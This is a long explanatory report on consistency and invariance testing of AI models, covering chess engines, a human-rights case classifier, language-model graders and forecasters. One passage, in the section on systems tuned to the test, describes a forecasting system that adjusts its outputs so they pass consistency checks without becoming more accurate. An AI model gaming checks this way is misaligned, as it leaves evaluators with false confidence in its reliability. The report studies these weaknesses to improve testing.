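The number of boards with gaps above 0.5 rose from about 25 to between 100 and 250, and the number with gaps above 0.75 rose from about 5 to between 40 and 100. Fluri and colleagues report an improvement of up to nine times. The second run appears to show an even larger improvement, but the ratio is imprecise because it is based on only about five random failures.

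Some of the extra failures may also be very similar, because boards derived from a failing board keep most of its features. One of the random changes rotates the board by 180 degrees, which produces the same pair again. So nine times as many failing boards do not necessarily mean nine times as many separate weaknesses.

Gaps above 0.05 became less common even though the search rewards inconsistency. This may be because it rewards large gaps, and the boards that produce them are not the ones that produce many small gaps. Suppose that 5% of random boards are "sharp", meaning that one hidden move decides the game. Suppose also that 8% of sharp boards have gaps above 0.05 and 1% have gaps above 0.5, while 16% of the other boards have gaps above 0.05 and none have gaps above 0.5. A random search then finds gaps above 0.05 on 15.6% of boards and gaps above 0.5 on 0.05%. If a directed search raises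 the share of sharp boards to half, it finds gaps above 0.05 on 12% of boards and gaps above 0.5 on 0.5%.

The two searches may also not be directly comparable. The genetic search used only the half-turn, while the random search may have recorded the largest gap from seven transformations, as in the main test of Leela. In that case, the random search had more chances to exceed each threshold. If both had used the same transformations, the genetic search might have found more small gaps as well, and its advantage on large ones would be greater than the table shows.

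### Paraphrasing the most important fact

A search can also use information from inside the system. Fluri and colleagues did this with a model that predicts whether a case at the European Court of Human Rights involves a human rights violation. The model is small and built on a version of BERT, an early language model, that was trained on legal text. It reads a case as a list of facts, gives each fact a weight, and combines them into a probability. Its predictions matched the court's decisions about 82% of the time.

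The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo to reword 500 cases, one fact at a time, and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. In a sample paraphrase, GPT-3.5-turbo changed "the first applicant" to "the primary petitioner" and called a second-hand car a used automobile.

The random test used three paraphrases of each of ten facts per case. The model rarely changed its decision, and did so only when its original probability was close to 50%. The directed test used three paraphrases of only the fact the model weighted most heavily. This flipped the decision in half of the cases where the model had found no violation, and in 7% of those where it had found one. The directed test made a tenth as many attempts per case, so extra attempts can't explain why it found more changed decisions.

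The 50% applies to the smaller group. The model's published accuracy figures imply that it finds a violation in about three quarters of cases. If that also holds for these 500, about 18% flipped overall (a quarter of 50% plus three quarters of 7%).

Rewording a fact should not favour either side, so Fluri and colleagues take the imbalance as a sign that the model is strongly biased towards finding violations. Random paraphrasing had hardly revealed this bias. But the directed test needs the model's weights, which companies that sell access to their models usually keep private.

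### Choosing words by their effect on the answer

If a tester can see the probability of each answer but not the internal weights, hiding one word at a time can show which words matter. This method is called occlusion. If f is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, then

importance of a word = f(text) − f(text with the word hidden)

Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability that a film review is positive, but only 60% when "superb" is hidden. The importance of "superb" is the difference, 0.35. If no other word scores higher, the tester changes "superb".

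Chen and Besenk used occlusion to test four small models on film reviews, news stories and software problem reports. A larger language model changed the texts either by removing or weakening the most important word, for example by turning "superb" into "good", or by adding a misleading word from texts that the tested model had misclassified.

Such a search can easily go wrong, because the quickest way to change a model's answer is often to change the meaning of the text. The half-turned chess boards avoid this problem because the relation is exact. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) instead multiplies the share of changed answers by a measure of how similar the two texts are. In the paper's example, a mild misspelling changes 33% of answers and scores 0.87 for similarity, which gives 0.29. Deleting letters until "good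 for purpose" reads "od fr purpe" changes 68% of answers but scores only 0.11 for similarity, which gives 0.07, so the mild misspelling ranks higher in the search.

Chen and Besenk instead reject any change that fails either of two checks. One is the two-way check on meaning, in which each text must follow from the other. The other limits the increase in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, to about 35%. Without this limit, an answer may change simply because the new text is bad English.

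These checks removed most of the apparent failures. When the researchers deleted the most important word from each film review, one model changed its answer in 17.6% of the tests, but only 1.7% of the tests both changed the answer and passed the checks. The checks also reject some valid tests, so some of the discarded failures were real.

Choosing words by importance helped only a little. When the language model removed or weakened the most important word, 4.63% of tests produced a failure that passed the checks, compared with 3.91% when it did the same to a random word. This relative increase of about 18% is statistically significant. When the language model added misleading words, the rates were 2.76% and 2.67%, which are not clearly different.

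The study's headline figure, that explanation-guided testing finds 2.30 times as many verified failures, comes from comparing two guided methods with three simple ones, such as deleting a word or inserting one at random. The guided methods averaged 3.70%, and the simple methods averaged 1.61%. Most of that advantage seems to come from having a language model write the changes, since the guided methods did only slightly better than random word choice.

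The language model also made each test slower, taking 4.71 seconds against 0.22 for the simple methods. At these rates, weakening the most important word finds a verified failure about every 100 seconds, while simply deleting a word finds one about every 15 seconds. The slower method may still be better if people have to read the results, because human reviewers judged 74% of a sample of its changes to be natural and to keep the correct label, compared with 19% for simple deletion.

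Importance may have mattered so much more in the human rights cases because a court case can contain dozens of facts, most of which hardly affect the prediction, so a random choice often misses the ones that do. In a short film review, a random choice often hits one of the few words that could affect the answer. The two studies also scored failures differently, so the size of the gain is not directly comparable.

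### What a directed search can't measure

The failure rate in a directed search doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the search favors inputs that seem likely to fail. The second genetic run found gaps above 0.5 on 0.5% of boards, but we can't tell from that how often a player would meet one. The rule of three doesn't apply either, because a directed search that finds no failures in 3,000 tests may have missed the inputs that fail.

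*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. A search that is good at finding failures can be bad at estimating their probability. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that searches for individual failures tend to converge on one and leave others unexplored. Restarting the search with new boards, as Fluri and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

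A tester can sometimes recover the ordinary rate through importance sampling, which gives less weight to inputs that the search chose too often. If p(x) is the chance of meeting input x in ordinary use and q(x) is the chance that the search picks it, then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failures found in n tests

In the sharp-board example, the directed search picked sharp boards 50% of the time instead of 5%, so each failure counts as a tenth of a failure. The search's failure rate of 0.5% then becomes 0.05%, which is the correct rate for random boards. This correction doesn't work for the genetic algorithm, because each board depends on the ones before it and q(x) is hard to calculate.

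Researchers have recently applied similar methods to language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance sampling with 1,000 answers per request gave estimates of harmful output that mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift their sampling toward partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare failure. Both methods estimate how often a model's random choices lead to a bad answer, whereas an invariance test needs the failure rate over different inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies a closer problem, in which the inputs are random and the model always picks the most likely next word.

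Even a correct estimate applies only to inputs drawn from p(x). Leela's failures came from artificial boards with eight pieces and no pawns, which a chess player might never see. A tester who wants realistic failures could start from positions in real games and allow only legal moves as changes. The human rights paraphrases are more realistic, since a lawyer could easily have written either version.

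Unusual inputs also matter more when someone has a reason to look for them. If an applicant could try several wordings on the human rights model before filing a case, the ordinary failure rate would greatly understate the problem. The tester would then need to know how easily a determined person could find a wording that wins, which a directed search measures better.

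## What passing an invariance test does not show

A model can pass every invariance test and still be useless. For example, a bail model that refuses every application never changes its decision when a tester rewords the record, reorders the facts or changes the suspect's sex, so its flip rate is zero. It also gives the same decision on every repeat, and no directed search will find a violation. The model is useless because its decision doesn't depend on the case.

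A model that always gives the same answer can also pass some directional tests. For example, a worse criminal record should not turn a refusal of bail into a grant, and a model that always refuses bail can't break that rule. Similarly, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* points out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the tests for paraphrases, negation and total probability. This forecaster also passes the test for Bayes' rule, on which GPT-4 did worst, because both sides equal 0.5 × 0.5. It fails the test that Pr(A and B) equals Pr(A) × Pr(B given A), because the first is 50% and the second is 25%.

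To catch such a system, the tester should pair each irrelevant change with a small relevant one that must alter the answer. Suppose a library closes at six on Fridays and a reply says so. Adding "obviously" to the reply should not change its accuracy grade, but changing "six" to "seven" should lower it. In the earlier chess position with a White pawn on e7, swapping the colours should not change the judgment that the side with the pawn is winning. Giving Black the move should change it, because the Black king can then take the pawn and draw.

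The relevant and irrelevant changes should be about the same size. If the relevant change rewrites a whole paragraph and the irrelevant one alters a single word, a system could pass both tests by reacting only to how much of the text changed.

### Invariance and sensitivity

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues score the two kinds of change separately. Write J(x) for the verdict on an input x, and Tx for the changed version. Then

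S = Pr( J(x) = J(Tx) ) for changes that preserve the right answer

R = Pr( J(x) ≠ J(Tx) ) for changes that alter the right answer

S measures invariance as one minus the flip rate on irrelevant changes, and R measures sensitivity. A judge that is always right has S = 1 and R = 1. A judge that gives the same verdict on every input also has S = 1, but its R is 0.

S and R can vary independently. If we make two changed copies of each of 100 cases, one with an irrelevant change and one with a relevant change, we have 300 different texts. S depends on how many copies with irrelevant changes get the same verdict as their originals, and R depends on how many copies with relevant changes get a different verdict. Whatever verdicts a judge gives the originals, it can repeat them on any number of the first group and depart from them on any number of the second, because no text belongs to both groups.

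This proves only that S and R are logically independent. In practice, noise affects both. A grader that reverses its verdict at random on a fraction f of all changed inputs has S = 1 − f and R = f. An R of 0.3 could therefore be pure noise if S is 0.7, but not if S is 0.95, so testers should always report S with R.

Combining S and R into one score can let a useless judge pass. Suppose a test suite contains 900 irrelevant changes and 100 relevant ones, and the score is the overall pass rate. The constant judge passes all 900 tests with irrelevant changes and fails the other 100, so it scores 90%. A grader with S = 0.92 and R = 0.60 passes 828 + 60 = 888 tests, or 88.8%, and ranks below the constant judge. In general, if S has weight w in a weighted average of S and R, the constant judge scores w, so it passes if the pass mark is w or lower.

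The harmonic mean of S and R, 2SR/(S + R), is zero for the constant judge. But it is 0.5 for a judge that tosses a coin, which is higher than the 0.48 that a grader with the average S and R from Chen and colleagues' experiment would get.

Chen and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that no single score can separate a valid judge from a broken one. S + R − 1 is zero for the constant judge, the coin-tosser and any other judge that reacts equally often to both kinds of change, so a score clearly above zero does show some ability to tell the two kinds apart. But graders with the same score can still differ in ways that matter to users. A grader with S = 0.95 and R = 0.35 and one with S = 0.55 and R = 0.75 both score 0.3, but the first changes its verdict after 5% of irrelevant edits and the second after 45%.

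### Seven graders and overstated claims

Chen and colleagues measured S and R for seven model graders that judged whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some relevant edits widened a claim's scope, for example by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened the claim, for example by deleting "may". The irrelevant edits changed formatting, clause order or formality.

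One family of models wrote the edits, another checked them, and the graders came from other families. Three people who didn't know which sentence in each pair was the original then decided which one, if either, overstated the evidence. Of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim, a majority agreed that 246 did.

The researchers had good reason to let people decide whether an edit was relevant. In an earlier version of the procedure, an edit counted as relevant only if the checking model classified the edited claim as stronger. The model rejected all 12 strengthening edits that had passed its other checks. Keeping that rule would have left only changes that a model could easily detect, so the graders would have looked more sensitive than they were.

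The human readers also disagreed about whether two kinds of supposedly irrelevant edit, padding and extra explanation, left a claim unchanged, partly because phrases such as "as is well known" add a new claim. The researchers dropped both kinds, which left 96 irrelevant edits.

Each grader gave a grade, and the researchers chose the cut-off that turned grades into verdicts, which affects both scores. Suppose a grader's grade moves by at least one point after 15% of irrelevant edits and 60% of relevant ones, and by at least two points after 5% and 40%. Counting a one-point move as a changed verdict gives S = 0.85 and R = 0.60, while requiring two points gives S = 0.95 and R = 0.40. Another grader with S = 0.95 and R = 0.45 would look worse than the first at its one-point cut-off, but it is better than the first at its two-point cut-off, where both have the same S.

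For this reason, Chen and colleagues compared the graders at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, meaning that the graders changed their verdicts after about 5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but after only 32% of the edits that should have changed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with R = 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, with R = 0.093.

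Two of the graders had exactly the same invariance:

| Measure | Nemotron 3 Nano | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict unchanged after an irrelevant edit (S) | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Verdict changed after a relevant edit (R) | 44.7% | 24.5% |
| R for edits that widen a claim | 47.4% | 36.2% |
| R for edits that strengthen a claim | 42.3% | 14.0% |

An invariance test would rank Nemotron and DeepSeek equal, because both changed their verdicts after 9.4% of irrelevant edits. But out of 100 relevant edits, Nemotron would change its verdict after about 45 and DeepSeek after about 24. DeepSeek changed its verdict after 14.0% of strengthening edits, which is not much more often than after irrelevant ones. A changed verdict from DeepSeek is also weaker evidence that the edit was relevant. With equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant edits, about 83% of Nemotron's changes of verdict would follow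 a relevant edit (44.7 out of 54.1), compared with 72% of DeepSeek's.

All seven graders noticed edits that widened a claim more often than edits that strengthened one, by an average of 12 percentage points. Removing a hedge such as "may" was the hardest edit to notice (R = 0.210). This matters to anyone who uses a model to check scientific writing, because deleting a hedge is an easy way to overstate a result.

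R counts any change of verdict, including a change in the wrong direction, so it can overstate how well a grader understood the edit. R can also understate this if the human readers misjudged some edits. The study's 96 irrelevant edits included no changes in length, which are known to affect graders, so S is probably too high. The cut-offs gave only roughly equal invariance, from 0.906 to 0.979, because some graders used few different grades, which left few cut-offs to choose from.

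All seven graders are small or inexpensive models, and the task covers only one kind of judgment. The researchers planned to compare four domains but give no separate results for them. They predict that a majority vote over several runs would raise S without raising R, but have not tested this.

### Reversing the answer

If R counts changes in either direction, the tester should also report how many were in the right direction. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by clinicians. For each of 500 conversations, they picked one criterion and had a model write one answer that met it and one that broke it. A grader then judged each answer separately.

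The last column of the table shows what a coin toss would produce.

| Outcome | Pairs | Share | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed in the right direction | 186 | 37.7% | 25% |
| Verdict changed in the wrong direction | 88 | 17.8% | 25% |
| Verdict stayed the same | 219 | 44.4% | 50% |

R would be 55.6% on the 493 valid pairs, but almost a third of the changes went the wrong way. If every answer was as the researchers intended, the grader judged about 60% of the individual answers correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

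The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current graders. An even older small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the answers. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, but some answers may still have failed to meet or break the criterion as intended. The study also has no repeat baseline and reports a temperature of 1 for all its model queries, so noise may explain some of the changes in both directions.

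The researchers then left the answer alone and reversed the criterion. The verdict switched in 16.8% of pairs when a Gemma model had written the answer and in 32.2% when a Llama model had. For Gemma's answers, the grader decided in 82.4% of pairs that the answer met neither the criterion nor its opposite, which is close to how a constant judge behaves. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since an answer that mentions no dose meets neither "gives the correct dose" nor "gives an incorrect dose". A tester who wants the verdict to switch every time has to write the reversed criterion as a strict negation, such as "does not give the correct dose".

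### Errors that both versions share

Even a system that responds to relevant changes can pass an invariance test with wrong answers. An irrelevant change exposes an error only if the error depends on what changed. A model that adds a year to every prison sentence it recommends will add a year in both versions of a case. Leela's colour-swap test is an extreme example, because the network probably gets the same input for both positions and so makes the same mistakes.

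In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that persist when a model answers the same question again. They called an error "self-consistent" if the model's most likely reply was wrong and all 15 repeats gave the same answer. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, which are now old, on science and general knowledge questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeats, but self-consistent errors were about as common in larger models as in smaller ones, or slightly more common.

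If this pattern holds for newer models, repetition will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. The researchers tested a detection method that flags answers that vary between repeats. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it identified the wrong one 82% to 92% of the time when the error varied, depending on the model and the questions. When the error was self-consistent, it did so only 36% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It can do worse than guessing because some right answers vary between repeats, while self-consistent errors never do.

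Rewording the question may expose some of these errors, but the study did not test this. Asking a different model is more promising. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong. When two models disagree, the tester knows that at least one is wrong, just as when one model gives different answers to two versions of a question. But models that learned the same misconception from similar training data will still give the same wrong answer.

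### Untested changes and systems tuned to the test

A pass covers only the kinds of change the tester tried. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs invariance and directional tests on model graders. When Gemma 3 4B compared pairs of answers in the paper's experiments, it changed its preference on 0.4% of exact repeats but after 13.8% of irrelevant changes.

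An AI judge may also be sensitive to changes in text that the tester left alone. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored chatbot conversations out of ten. Listing the marking criteria in a different order changed 15.9% of its scores by more than a point, compared with 4.0% when the scoring was repeated with no changes. One conversation's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0. Changing only the conversations would not have revealed this sensitivity to the order of the criteria.

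A pass means even less if the developers tuned the system to the test. A forecasting system can pass the negation test by asking a model for both f(A) and f(not A) and reporting

g(A) = ( f(A) + 1 − f(not A) ) / 2

A system can make a model's forecasts consistent by adjusting them before reporting them. If the model gives 50% for A and 70% for not A, the system can subtract 10 points from each and report 40% and 60%. The two reported forecasts always sum to 100%, however inaccurate the model is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tested a more general version of this method with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. The system did better on the checks it had adjusted its answers to satisfy, but its forecasts were not reliably more accurate.

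Testers can guard against this by keeping some kinds of change secret and writing new ones for each test, but they still can't cover everything. Fluri and colleagues warn that even a future model that passes all the simple checks would not deserve complete trust.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

For a system that answers yes or no, the flip rate sets limits on accuracy, but they are very wide. Half of the answers in the pairs that flip must be right and half wrong, while the remaining answers could all be right or all be wrong. So

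flip rate / 2 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − flip rate / 2

A system with a flip rate of 2% could have any accuracy from 1% to 99%. Experiments on questions with known answers can show whether stable answers tend to be right.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested 16 models on six sets of questions. They measured how stable each answer was when they reworded the question, when they repeated it exactly, and when they put a sentence before it that was on the same topic but irrelevant to the answer. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50%.

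| Question set | Rewording | Exact repeats | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 84% | 86% | 92% |
| Long factual texts (FActScore) | 83% | 86% | 87% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 78% | 81% | 85% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 77% | 79% | 82% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 63% | 64% | 72% |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 55% | 58% | 60% |

Stability predicted accuracy well in arithmetic but hardly at all in statistics, where Wu and colleagues found a cluster of questions that the models consistently got wrong. A tester therefore can't assume that a link between stability and accuracy on one kind of question will hold on another.

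Consistency across rewordings of a question predicted accuracy slightly less well than consistency across repeats of the same question. The researchers suspect that some of the model-written paraphrases changed the meaning. If so, some right answers looked unstable because the question had changed.

Stable answers can be more likely to be right than unstable ones and still be mostly wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of hard questions, stability under rewording differed from accuracy by an average of 41 percentage points, so a 90% stable answer could not be assumed to have a 90% chance of being right.

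Comparisons of whole systems also give mixed results on whether consistency goes with accuracy. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that among larger models, those that answered paraphrases more consistently tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.79), while among smaller models they tended to be less accurate (−0.51). A weak model can be consistent because it gives the same sort of answer to everything. The six language models that played chess ranked almost the same by stability as by accuracy, but two equally strong versions of Stockfish differed in consistency.

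In Hassell and colleagues' results, the relationship reversed between two tasks with the same three graders. The graders scored chatbot conversations out of ten in MT-Bench and marked solutions to school mathematics problems as right or wrong in GSM8K. The relevant changes made an answer worse or added a requirement that the answer did not meet.

| Task | Grader | Accuracy | Verdict changed after an irrelevant change | Noticed a relevant change |
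|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 49.6% | 2.4% | 53.0% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 90.8% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

On MT-Bench, the steadiest grader was the least accurate of the three, while on GSM8K the steadiest was the most accurate. On both tasks, the more accurate a grader was, the more of the relevant changes it detected, although three graders are too few to establish a general rule.

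Gemma's results on GSM8K also show that high accuracy can hide low sensitivity. Gemma graded 90.8% of the original solutions correctly but detected only 9.2% of the relevant changes. This can happen when most of the original solutions are right, because a grader that approves nearly everything will then seem accurate.

The last column should be read with care because the two tests used different thresholds when DeepSeek graded MT-Bench. A change of up to one point counted as stable, but any drop counted as noticing a relevant change. A grader whose scores varied randomly by half a point would always pass the invariance test and would often appear to notice a flaw. The figures also depend on which model writes the changes. Using a different one moved the flip rates by an average of 0.5 percentage points and the rates in the last column by 7.5.

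In forecasting, some consistency checks predict accuracy much better than others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* compared models' consistency with their accuracy on questions with known outcomes. For the rule that Pr(A and B) equals Pr(A) × Pr(B given A), which a forecaster that always answers 50% breaks, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.69 to 0.92, depending on the questions and the measure. It was 0.13 to 0.61 for paraphrases and −0.36 to 0.67 for negation. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their forecasting errors at only 0.38 and 0.55, so consistency with the probability rule seems to reflect something besides general ability. But the study covered only a few models and tested some of them more than once with different prompts.

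A tester who wants to rely on consistency needs evidence that consistent answers are more likely to be right for the system and task in question. Suppose a court has 400 old cases on which experts agree about the right decision, and a model gives stable answers on 300 of them. If 85% of the stable answers are right but only 55% of the unstable ones are, stability helps predict correctness in similar cases. The developers must not have tuned the model on those 400 cases. The tester should also check that rewording the cases adds information beyond what exact repeats provide.

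Such evidence is harder to get for cases that no expert can decide, because the cases with known answers are usually easier. Forecasting avoids this problem because the answers eventually become known. The forecasting study includes 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can rank forecasters by consistency now and, once the questions resolve, see whether the more consistent ones were more accurate.

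## What to do after a failed test

Suppose a town asks a forecasting model how likely its river is to flood before April. One wording of the question gets a forecast of 0.7 and another gets 0.1. The town will put up barriers if the chance is above 0.3, so the two forecasts lead to different decisions.

The tester should first ask both versions again, because repeated calls cost little and need no human judgement. Twenty calls per wording would be plenty. If the first wording keeps getting forecasts near 0.7 and the second near 0.1, the wording is causing the gap. If forecasts for both wordings range from 0.1 to 0.7, the gap is noise. The tester should count only the new calls, because the pair was noticed for its large gap, which may have been partly luck.

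Fluri and colleagues say that nobody should trust a model for high-stakes decisions if it often contradicts itself, even if the cause is only randomness. Averaging several answers to the same question reduces random inconsistency, but it doesn't help when the wording causes the inconsistency.

The next step is to check again that the change was irrelevant. For example, the first wording may have asked whether the river would overflow its banks, and the second whether it would flood the town. A river can overflow into empty fields, so answers of 0.7 and 0.1 could both be right. Repeating the calls can't reveal this difference in meaning. About 38% of the LLMORPH violations that people checked by hand were false alarms, so this step can save a lot of work.

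Then the tester should check whether the difference would change a decision. If the forecasts had been 0.05 and 0.15, the town would have left the barriers in storage either way. Such a violation can wait, but it is worth recording because the same sensitivity to wording could change the decision when a forecast is closer to the threshold.

### Withholding the answer

A user usually can't change the model but can refuse to rely on an answer that depends on the wording. The town could ignore both forecasts and ask a hydrologist.

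To do this routinely, the user has to ask the model every real question in at least two versions, which at least doubles the number of calls. Someone who judges better than the model also has to decide the withheld cases. For example, a grandmaster can't settle a disagreement between two of Leela's scores, though a longer search often can. Withholding also doesn't catch errors that all versions share.

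For model graders, the usual response is to run every comparison in both orders and, if the preference changes, declare a tie or send the case to a person, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends.

Suppose a grader judges 100 pairs of answers twice, with an irrelevant change the second time, and reverses its verdict on 20 of them. This takes 200 calls. If the 80 consistent verdicts are accepted and a person judges the other 20 pairs at five minutes each, the reading takes 1 hour 40 minutes, compared with more than eight hours for all 100. The 80 accepted verdicts may still include mistakes. Even a grader that chose at random would agree with itself on about 50 of the 100 pairs, and about half of those verdicts would be wrong.

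Sending only the inconsistent verdicts to a person saves much less work when the grader is weaker. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs. Reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a Qwen model and 76.2% for a Llama model. A person would have to read about three quarters of the Llama model's pairs.

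Declaring a tie when the two orders disagree avoids reading the disputed pairs, but it discards information. If one answer in each pair is better, the grader was right in one order and wrong in the other on all 20 disputed pairs. A single call in a random order would have got about ten of them right, while a tie gets none. In *Judging the Judges*, the tie rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on one set of comparisons. On a set of adversarial pairs, it lowered every grader's accuracy by 3 to 13 points because it discarded correct verdicts on clear-cut cases. A more detailed prompt, with marking criteria and a request for step-by-step reasoning, reduced disagreements and therefore ties.

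### Averaging over the versions

A user who needs a number can average the scores instead. In some cases this makes the result invariant by construction. Let G be a set of changes that should not matter, including the change that does nothing, and define

g(x) = average of f(Tx) over every change T in G

For the colour swap in chess, G has two members: leave the position alone, or swap the colours. The system scores the same two positions whether it starts from the original or its colour-swapped twin, because swapping twice restores the board. The two averages are therefore equal, however inconsistent f is. (The scores must be from the point of view of the player to move, or the signs will cancel.) The same argument works for all 16 versions of a board without pawns or castling rights, because making any two of those changes in a row has the same effect as one change in the set.

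Paraphrases don't form a closed set like this. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. A system that averages the model's answers to each question and its paraphrase will report about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase, which is just as inconsistent as before. Averaging over a fixed list of wordings solves this only for the wordings on that list.

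A consistent average can also be wrong. The town's forecasts of 0.7 and 0.1 average to 0.4. If the true value is 0.1, the second wording gave the right forecast and averaging made it worse, so the town will put up barriers it doesn't need.

There is still something to be said for the average. If v is the true value, then

½ [ (0.7 − v)² + (0.1 − v)² ] = (0.4 − v)² + 0.09

The left side is the mean squared error of the two forecasts, and (0.4 − v)² is the squared error of their average. Whatever v is, the average's squared error is 0.09 lower than the expected squared error from choosing one of the wordings at random. With v = 0.1, the two forecasts have squared errors of 0.36 and 0, which average 0.18, while the averaged forecast has a squared error of 0.09. So a user with no idea which wording to believe should prefer the average, at least by this measure.

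Averaging also hides how far apart the scores were. Forecasts of 0.41 and 0.39 average to 0.4, but so can two forecasts that differ widely, and somebody who sees only the 0.4 can't tell the two cases apart. The system should therefore record the separate scores before averaging them. A user can then average when the gap is small and withhold the answer when it is large.

Averaging is better suited to overall results than to single cases. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), model graders compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI, and tended to favour whichever video came first. Averaging over both orders gave the AI versions a win rate of 62.1%. Each side came first equally often, so neither gained from this preference. But the win rate doesn't show whether the graders' judgments match people's. When the researchers kept the order fixed and took the majority of three runs, the grader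 agreed with people on only 59.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Even when the people and the grader were each unanimous, agreement was only 66.1%.

### One standard form

Rewriting every input into one standard form takes only one call to the model. If all versions of an input become the same text or board, any remaining difference between the model's answers is noise. Leela seems to use this method when it turns the board round for Black.

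The standard form may be the version that the model gets wrong. If the town always uses the first wording, it will always get 0.7 and never see the 0.1, so it will have no disagreement to record. A tester should therefore keep running some inputs in other forms.

Ordinary code can standardise dates, spacing and the order of fields in a record, but prose is harder to standardise. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to turn each forecasting question into a "canonical paraphrase" and answer that instead. Strong violations on paraphrases rose slightly, from 12.5% to 14.4%. The model did not always produce the same paraphrase, and the researchers suspect that the extra instructions confused it. Putting the facts into fixed fields might work better, but the fields could leave out a fact that matters.

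A developer can also build the symmetry into the system. A grader that scores each answer in a separate call can't be affected by their order, but it also can't compare them side by side. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small filter at every point in a picture, so they respond to a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that designs like this have often brought limited gains, and that more general networks trained on large amounts of data have often replaced them. It is also unclear how to design a network around "these two sentences mean the same thing", which, unlike a rotation, has no exact definition. A built-in symmetry guarantees only that the answers match, as with the patch for Stockfish's move order.

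### Why there is seldom a line to repair

When an ordinary program fails a metamorphic test, a programmer can usually trace the calculation to the point where it goes wrong. The equation solver that failed when its equations were reordered had a faulty rule for choosing which equation to work from, and a programmer could rewrite that rule. Terragni explains that a language model's failure may instead come from billions of parameters, shaped by training data that the tester never saw. The people who run the system can change the prompt or filter the outputs, but neither removes the cause.

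Finding part of the cause of a failure may not show where to fix it. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied MedGemma-4B, a small model that answers questions about chest X-rays. When asked "Is there pleural effusion?" about one image, the model gave "yes" a probability of more than 99.9% relative to "no". When asked "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same, it gave "yes" only about 35%.

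The researchers looked inside the network for activity that differed between the two questions. One feature, in layer 17, measured 0 on the first question and 268 on the second. When they removed this difference, the probability of "yes" for the second question rose from 35% to about 88%. That reversed the answer but undid only 28% of the shift in log-odds between the two questions, so other parts of the network must have contributed. The test covered only this one pair of questions.

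They then retrained different parts of the network to see which repair worked best. Retraining layers 15 to 19, around the suspect feature, reduced the average gap between paraphrases by 80%, while retraining the first 11 layers reduced it by 86%. The researchers suggest that changing the early layers may prevent the sensitivity to wording from arising.

### Prompting for consistency

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried to make two OpenAI models more consistent by changing the prompt. They told each model to write down the opposite of the question it received and then answer both together, so that it would answer the same pair whichever of the two it was given. The table shows the share of strong violations before and after this change.

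| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrases | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |

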